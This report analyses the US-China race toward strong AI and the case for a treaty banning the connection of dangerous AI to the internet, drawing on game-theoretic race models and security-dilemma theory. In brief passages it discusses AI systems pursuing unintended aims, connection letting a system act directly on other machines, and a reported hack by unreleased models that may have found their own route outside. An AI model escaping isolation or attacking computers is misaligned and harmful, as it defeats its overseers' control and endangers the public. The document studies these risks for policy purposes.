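# The race to build strong AI, and whether nations could agree to keep a dangerous AI off the internet

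## Strong AI, its developers and the question of connecting it

A few companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power, and each has reason to fear that the other country will get there first. A government in that position may build or use a system before its own experts think it is safe. One proposed remedy is a shared ban on connecting a dangerous AI to the internet or releasing it in any other way. Several words in that proposal have loose everyday meanings, and rival states would need to define them more precisely in an agreement.

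### Terms

*Strong AI* is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. For example, a single program that could work as a firm's accountant, programmer or lawyer, doing each job at least as well as a competent human, would be strong AI. Philosophers also use the phrase for a machine that really has a mind. This report does not use it in that sense, because the argument about racing does not depend on whether a machine has a mind.

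Policy writers mostly call strong AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they disagree on how to define it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes each contributor's own definition because the editors did not impose one. Most of the definitions describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy, but how wide a range and how much autonomy remain unsettled. The vagueness may soon start to matter, since Brundage forecasts in the collection that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer.

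*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A single system would qualify if it beat the leading mathematicians at mathematics, the leading diplomats at bargaining, and the leading people in almost every other profession at their own work. Nobody has built such a system. Madison Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, that even the companies' internal models are not yet superintelligent.

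A *dangerous AI* is a system that could cause mass harm if people misused it or if it pursued aims its developers did not intend. It need not be strong AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD. The model also linked several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take total control of a machine. A criminal group with such a model would have a dangerous AI even if the model did only what the group asked.

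*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI.

*Connection* means letting an AI send data to, or act on, computers outside its developer's closed systems. An assistant that reads a customer's e-mail and books a flight on an airline's website is connected. *Isolation* means running an AI on machines with no link to outside networks, such as servers in a locked room where staff type questions at a terminal and carry the answers out on paper.

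*Release* means making an AI available to people outside the organisation that built it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. A release can also be partial, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 large organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but to no one else.

*Open weights* are the most complete form of release. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with the hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people who download such a model can modify it without restriction. Some licences legally forbid certain uses, but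 they don't technically prevent them.

Releasing a model is separate from connecting it to the internet. A company may let its own staff use an unreleased model that browses the web, and somebody else may download open weights and run them on a computer with no network card. Once the weights are public, however, each person who downloads them, rather than the developer, decides whether to connect the model. A government that wanted to keep an open-weight model off the internet would therefore have to act before the weights were published.

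### Who is competing

Ferguson distinguishes a race among companies from one between the United States and China, and estimates that there are around five serious companies, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, while the strongest American ones do not. But OpenAI, Google and Amazon have each published the weights of some less capable models, and Alibaba has kept some of its larger ones closed.

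The Chinese companies are a few months behind. The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each important open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on a common index and the release of the open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on that day with 368 points to Kimi's 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

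Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The lag also depends on the skill measured. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). He said this before Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3, which trailed by 95 days on Raschka's index.

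All the measurements compare public models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between the countries' strongest systems could be larger or smaller than these figures. That gap is what matters to a government trying to guess how close its rival is.

The gap between the United States and China is clearer in compute than in scores, partly because of American export controls on advanced chips. But a company can come close to a leading model with much less compute than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, having trained it with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh as many. On Epoch's index of capabilities, GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi K2.5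 scores 148, a difference well inside the margin of error.

Companies build these systems, but the American and Chinese governments set the terms and are also customers. In a March 2026 framework, the White House referred to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" and asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. The American military used Anthropic's Claude to analyse data during its operations against Iran, though Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated how much AI mattered. Ferguson says China trails America in chips and in its best models, but not in electricity generation or in how fast it can build data centres. Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, note that the Chinese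 government also supports the development of open-weight models. The two countries' presidents met in Beijing in May 2026.

Because companies own the systems, "a government connects its AI" usually means that a government orders a company to connect its AI to the internet, permits it to, or knowingly does nothing to stop it. An agreement between states would bind these companies only as far as each state was willing and able to control its own.

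### What current models do, and how developers connect them

The strongest evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026 comes from models the public cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician, working with a research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems, and that the advances extend to science, cybersecurity and AI research.

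A second result bears more directly on relations between states. Anthropic (2026) announced on December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography scrambles information so that only the holder of a key can read it, and banks, hospitals and messaging services depend on it. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a routine software patch will not remove them, and users have to switch to different cryptography. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. They reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods. They have also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years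 away to the first half of 2027. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031. A state that found such a weakness and kept it secret could read a good deal of its rivals' traffic until they switched.

Developers routinely connect ordinary models. A chatbot runs in a company's data centre and sends its answers to customers over the internet, which counts as a connection in the sense above. Most of the closed models in Epoch AI's database are available to other companies' software in the same way. AI *agents*, which plan and carry out tasks of several steps with little human oversight, go further, and the Singapore Consensus includes "taking actions on the web" among the things they typically do. The practice is common enough that there is an open standard for linking models to outside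 tools, the Model Context Protocol, listed in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A rule against connecting any AI to the internet would therefore shut down most of the industry, and nobody in this debate proposes one. The question concerns the strongest systems, some of which companies have not yet released. Unreleased systems can still have access to outside computers. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased AI models. If so, those models must have had some route to computers outside their developer's control, which they either were given or found themselves.

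### The argument in five premises

The case for a shared prohibition, and for doubting that an unsupported promise would be enough, runs as follows.

1. **Governments expect a large gain from leading.** The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that if the United States does not win in AI, "it's game over". The gain may be military or economic, and it may consist largely in denying the same thing to a rival.

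2. **Racing rewards speed over care.** Testing and security take time and money, and a competitor that spends less on them can move sooner. Brundage argues that companies are already cutting corners for this reason and that countries have the same incentive.

3. **A dangerous AI can do far more harm once it has a connection.** An isolated system affects the world only through the people who read its output and choose to act on it. With a connection it can reach other machines directly, at the speed of a computer and in many places at once.

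4. **Each government would connect its own system if it feared that a rival was about to.** An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as knowing that the technology is unsafe and fearing the other side's success more. All countries would share the risk of catastrophe, it reasons, while the winner alone would enjoy the prize, so each side has a motive to launch an unfinished system first.

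5. **An agreement removes that fear only if the parties can detect a breach and answer it in time.** Supporters of a ban accept this. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement, since some countries might be reckless even if most understood the danger.

The premises imply that neither government can rely on holding back alone, and that signing an agreement changes little unless each side can see what the other is doing and respond effectively. A government might end up with a system it does not trust because it expects to gain from building one and is in a hurry. The prohibition applies to connecting the system rather than, for example, to training it, because the system could do more harm once connected.

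Each premise can also fail separately, with different consequences. If connecting a dangerous AI to the internet adds little to the harm it can do, the treaty would prohibit the wrong act. If fear of a rival would not lead a government to connect a system it thought dangerous, a treaty may be of little use. If both premises hold but nobody could detect a breach in time, the agreement might harm a government that kept it. The following sections test the premises, beginning with what governments expect to gain and their reasons to hurry.

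## What an arms race is and why governments hurry

People use the word "race" for several kinds of competition over AI, and each kind gives a government a different reason to hurry.

In an *arms race*, each side builds up its forces because the other does, and neither becomes safer. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described the two states' military preparations as "intimately and directly interrelated" in an essay reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1987). *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, applies a stricter test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, two rivals of roughly comparable strength must both be raising military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation,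 but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25.

Commercial competition has a different aim. *AI and Arms Races*, from the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, points out that the leading AI companies seek profit and measure success by revenue and market share. A company that comes second can still be profitable, and its rival's success doesn't threaten its survival the way a hostile army threatens a country's.

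A race for a single prize ends when somebody wins it. The race to land people on the Moon was one, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan invoked it as a model for AI. This kind of race gives a government the most reason to use a system it doesn't trust, because a state that loses can't catch up later, as it could in an arms race. The pressure on governments to use AI they don't trust therefore depends partly on whether AI offers such a prize.

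### The security dilemma

Two states can arm against each other even if neither wants to attack, because the steps one takes to protect itself make the other less secure, and the other responds. This is called the *security dilemma*, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of it. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except burglars, but states have few such harmless precautions. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, Britain saw a threat of invasion.

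Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse at some times than at others, depending on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, a state might need only 50 cents to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces. The rival then needs only 25 cents to offset that, and the responses shrink until the build-up stops at about two dollars in all. If attack has the advantage, offsetting a dollar might take $1.50, so each response is larger than the last and the build-up has no natural end. An advantage for attack also benefits whoever strikes first, so a frightened state has less time to find out what its rival intends.

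The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fortresses can't be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that builds only fortresses shows that it wants only to defend itself. If the same weapons serve both purposes, peaceful states buy the same things as aggressors and look like aggressors to each other. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

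| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

In cyber operations, AI probably belongs in the most dangerous box. Ferguson cites the analyst Naveen Krishnan's point that an attacker needs to find only one flaw in a target, while a defender has to find and patch them all before any attacker arrives. Ferguson allows that defence may regain the advantage over time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large software companies and banks first to try to help defenders. But the flaws a model finds for repair can also be used in an attack, and a foreign government looking at the data centre from outside cannot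 tell which use its owner intends. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue more generally that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical.

In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even strong AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker could never test the plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network. Jervis thought that when two nuclear states are vulnerable to each other, the effect is similar to defence having the advantage, because neither can gain by attacking. If Fearon is right, the United States and China face a severe security dilemma over their computer networks but a much milder one over national survival.

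Leaders act on what they believe, however. In 1914 most European governments thought that attackers had the advantage and that whoever mobilised first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but by then they were at war. Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if AI had not made such a strike possible.

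### Four reasons to hurry

A *decisive advantage* is a lead big enough for its holder to disarm or coerce a rival, and lasting enough that the rival cannot recover in time. The fear that somebody else will get one is the motive for racing that matters most to the case for a shared ban. The same fear arose in the American debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Supporters, whom Jervis quotes, thought that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how much their country could lose and still survive, and people now disagree about the same question over AI. Vice President JD Vance has said that if America paused to work on safety it might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

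Ferguson thinks Beijing has the more rational fear, since the United States is likely to reach strong AI first. He suggests that President Xi might reasonably expect an American cyberattack before China finishes its military build-up, and might move first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips. Ferguson infers most of this from China's position. He quotes only one Chinese official, Chen Yixin, the head of state security, who called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and for "special protection of national strategic assets". Chen's words are consistent with Ferguson's account, but an official with more ordinary security worries could have said the same.

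Economic gain is a motive with better historical support, though it takes longer to produce an advantage. Scharre compares AI with industrialisation. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe produced 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. An economic lead that large becomes a military one, but in Europe's case this took more than a century and did not depend on who had the best steam engine in a given year.

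Prestige is harder to identify as a motive because governments seldom cite it. Jervis noted that a superpower might match its rival's missiles even when more missiles wouldn't make it safer, because other countries could see a failure to respond as a retreat from world leadership. The AI Action Plan's comparison with the space race appeals to a similar motive.

Companies also press governments to hurry. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million in a year by June 2026. According to Ferguson, the fund argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May President Trump postponed an order on voluntary model reviews, saying that America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. Anthropic urged American policymakers that month to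 "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening China's access to chips. The company may well believe this is necessary for safety, but it would also gain from weaker competitors.

Wallace's definition rightly excludes pressure from inside a country. A reliable agreement with China would remove the cause of the United States' hurry if that cause is mainly fear of China, but would leave much of it in place if the United States hurries mainly because its companies want to grow.

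### Could anyone gain a decisive advantage?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI development is a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), they argue that it has no finish line and that the leaders' progress tends to help their rivals advance too. Google published the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

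Rivals can also copy a model through *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated forms of distillation, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents.

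Adoption also slows a leader down. An army or a firm has to reorganise its work around a new model before gaining much from it, so a few months' lead in developing models can disappear while the leader is still training its staff. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition", which the side with the more adaptable organisations will win.

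These arguments are stronger against a permanent lead than against a brief one. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson replies that for at least six months the United States has the model and China does not. An attacker that can break into a rival's networks may not need longer, because software needs no factories and little reorganisation. But Arbel and Tokson point out that much of China's nuclear force is not networked, so an American cyberattack could do great damage and still leave China able to retaliate.

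Arbel and Tokson consider whether an AI that improves itself could compound its advantage into a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it, and think competitors would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. A government responsible for national defence might reasonably not want to rely entirely on that forecast. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some technologies don't spread to competitors. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and a few firms have kept theirs in the machines that print the advanced chips AI depends on, because both technologies require factories and skills that engineers cannot learn from a paper.

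### Testing the arms-race label on America and China

Scharre applied Wallace's measure to the two countries and found that they were not in an AI arms race. Their strength is roughly comparable and each plans with the other in mind, but they were spending too little. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre gave a more recent figure of roughly 1 percent in the interview with Rodriguez. If the Pentagon doubled that in a single year, its whole budget would grow by only about 1 percent.

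The test leaves out private money, although companies do most of the spending on AI. Ferguson considers forecasts that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Scharre excludes private money because most of it does not go into weapons, which was a natural choice in 2021. Since then the American military has used Claude, a commercial model, in a war, so a company's investment can add to a state's military power without appearing in any defence budget.

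Ferguson distinguishes the companies' race from the superpowers' race. He compares the companies to the mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new and very profitable market while the authorities look on. The US government's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns. The companies would be in a hurry even if China had no AI industry, because they would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue each year to earn a 10 percent return on a $9 trillion investment. Ferguson compares the superpowers' race to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he calls the analogy imperfect. He believes that calming the rivalry between the states would also reduce the pressure on the companies. It would probably do so only in part, because the companies would still need a return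 on their investment.

The clearest evidence of rivalry between the governments is that the United States is trying to slow China down. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the latest restriction, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

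Early reports suggest that the pressure is having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. They say Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that DeepSeek has limited its free users to save computing power.

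This evidence is recent and mostly from anonymous sources, and some of the delay began before the rule. It still weakens the claim that rivals always copy quickly. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May, when Chinese developers could more easily rent American chips and query American models. But Z.ai released a smaller model in late November and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Scarcity may slow Chinese companies, but they may also learn from it to manage with less.

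American policy has also been mixed. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader set of chip controls after protests from industry and allies. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that on the day officials issued the new rule, Trump described relations with China as "very good" and suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed some restrictions to avoid upsetting them. Many members of Congress want tighter controls.

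This evidence suggests that the two countries are in a security dilemma and also in a fast commercial competition. The chip controls show that one government treats its rival's progress as a loss to its own security, though neither government's military spending on AI yet resembles the dreadnought or missile build-ups.

### Whether "race" describes Chinese policy

American officials say openly that they want the United States to lead in AI. The AI Action Plan makes global dominance the goal and predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the United States "the global leader" while announcing the chip rule. Democrats have used similar language. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has warned that a country that falls behind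 China in AI will fall behind everywhere.

Chinese statements are more mixed. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are mostly about use instead, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Sceptics of the race story can fairly say that a government focused on reaching superintelligence first would have chosen different targets. They can add that China encourages its companies to release their model weights openly, where American rivals can use them, and that a state would be unlikely to do this if it expected its best models to give it a decisive advantage.

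Neither point settles the matter. Publishing weights makes sense for a country that is behind, because it wins users and erodes the leader's profits, and China might stop publishing them if it caught up. A country can also spread AI through its economy and still want the strongest model. The sceptics have shown that China's published plans do not describe a rush to build a single decisive AI system, but Beijing might still be alarmed if it thought Washington was about to build one.

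Arbel and Tokson also worry that calling the competition a race speeds it up. A government that says it is racing invests more, its rival sees the investment as hostile, and the belief that they are racing becomes true. Trump's reason for postponing his order in May fits this account, since his wish to stay ahead of China delayed even a voluntary safeguard.

One reply is that a security dilemma can arise without anyone talking about a "race". In Jervis's example, the British navy threatened German trade because of what its ships could do, and politer speeches would not have changed that. If American officials stopped using the word but kept the chip controls, Beijing would have little reason to relax. Sarah Kreps offers another reply in the RAND collection. She argues that the dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before strong AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's abilities,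 so a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. Her argument depends on openness, but the laboratories keep their strongest models private, and a faster race between secretive competitors would give each side less time to correct its misjudgments.

### Hurrying to develop and hurrying to deploy

A government can hurry to develop AI, by getting stronger systems built sooner, or to deploy it, by putting systems to use sooner. There is plenty of evidence of the first, including the money going into data centres, the White House's request that Congress create no new regulator, and the effort to deny chips to China.

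The evidence for hurried deployment comes mainly from the armed forces. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an "AI acceleration strategy" in January 2026. He has also said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which an AI may pursue aims its makers did not intend. Ferguson credits Shyam Sankar, of the defence contractor Palantir, with a plan to put new models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Arbel and Tokson report that both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

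As Scharre acknowledges, armed forces also have strong reasons to want equipment that works. They sometimes hurry for reasons unrelated to any enemy. While developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, the American military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which the programme's manager blamed on a funding deadline. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Building AI quickly does not always mean releasing it or connecting it to the internet quickly. Anthropic built Mythos Preview amid fierce competition and then withheld it from the public. A government could likewise push its laboratories as hard as possible and still keep the resulting systems offline. A ban on connecting such systems would permit this, so both sides could honour it while still racing to build the system that each fears the other will connect.

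## How racing reduces the care taken over safety

The second premise in the case for a shared ban is that competitors take less care over safety when they race. To make a model safe, developers have to test it, guard it against theft and find out whether it pursues the aims they intended. That work takes staff, compute and months that could go into building the next model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that building strong AI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than building it safely, and that those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first.

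A developer that drops every precaution might win the race and then be ruined by a disaster it caused. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out how much safety a self-interested competitor would give up. Several of them start from a model that three Oxford researchers published in 2013.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

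*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A more capable team can therefore lose to a less capable one that takes fewer precautions.

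The winner runs its system, which works with probability s, the level of safety the winner chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never run their systems.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, or what it would lose if the rival won divided by what it would lose in a disaster. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that detests its rival still has low enmity if it expects to survive a defeat but not a disaster. Vance's fear that Americans might end up "enslaved" implies a figure much closer to 1.

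Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### A worked example with two teams

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. To overtake it, the laggard has to set its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's.

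Call the lead Δ and the leader's safety s. A laggard that stays behind gets 1 − e if the leader's system works, which happens with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). A laggard that overtakes wins with safety just under s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. If it chose a higher level, the laggard would cut its own precautions and win. Choosing a lower level would add danger without improving the leader's chance of winning, since it already wins at Δ/e.

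With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. In the second case, if the leader chose safety of 0.6, the laggard would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4, the laggard would get 0.2 either way, so it would have no reason to overtake.

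The enmity that matters in this calculation is the laggard's, because the laggard decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, so their paper doesn't address whose enmity matters, but the distinction is important for the United States and China. If the United States leads, how careful it can be without being overtaken depends on how much China fears losing.

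That complicates Anthropic's advice to "lock in" a lead by further restricting China's access to chips. In this model, a longer lead does make the leader safer, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public while it expected to stay ahead for some months. But measures that lengthen the lead may also make losing look worse to the country behind. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while the laggard's enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

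### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the capabilities teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when there are two teams.

| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 0% |
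| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

A larger µ means that skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners on safety. When µ is 2, the gap in capability between two teams can be up to twice what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether. Raising µ or reducing enmity always lowers the risk.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When µ and enmity are both 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five, because the best two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the chance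 falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. When there are enough firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off, on average, if anyone builds strong AI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stayed out would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

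In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. The paper compares this to AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was. A team in that position can't tell whether the race is close, so it has no particular reason to take risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, two leading teams that are nearly level can see that they are, and both drop most of their precautions.

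When enmity is high, private knowledge is riskier than no knowledge but safer than openness. A team that knows only its own strength takes risks with safety if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak, which is less likely than the top two being close in strength. At lower enmity, openness can be safer than private knowledge, as the last column of the table shows.

### How decisive the race is

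The team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first one wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a better score brings victory. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better score always wins and the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by enmity, so the later model confirms the formula in the worked example. Decisiveness is separate from the size of the prize. The decisive advantage that governments fear a rival will gain would enter this model through enmity.

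Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also revised the earlier finding on information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and sharply cut their precautions. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that.

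This is because cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning when luck largely decides the race. If two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent when m is 10, but only to about 52 percent when m is 1. When m is low, states that know they are level therefore have little reason to gamble, and states that know they are far apart still compete less. The conclusion that knowing about rivals raises the danger therefore applies to races between bitter enemies where luck matters little, and is not a general argument for government secrecy.

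The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which alone would explain much of the hurry.

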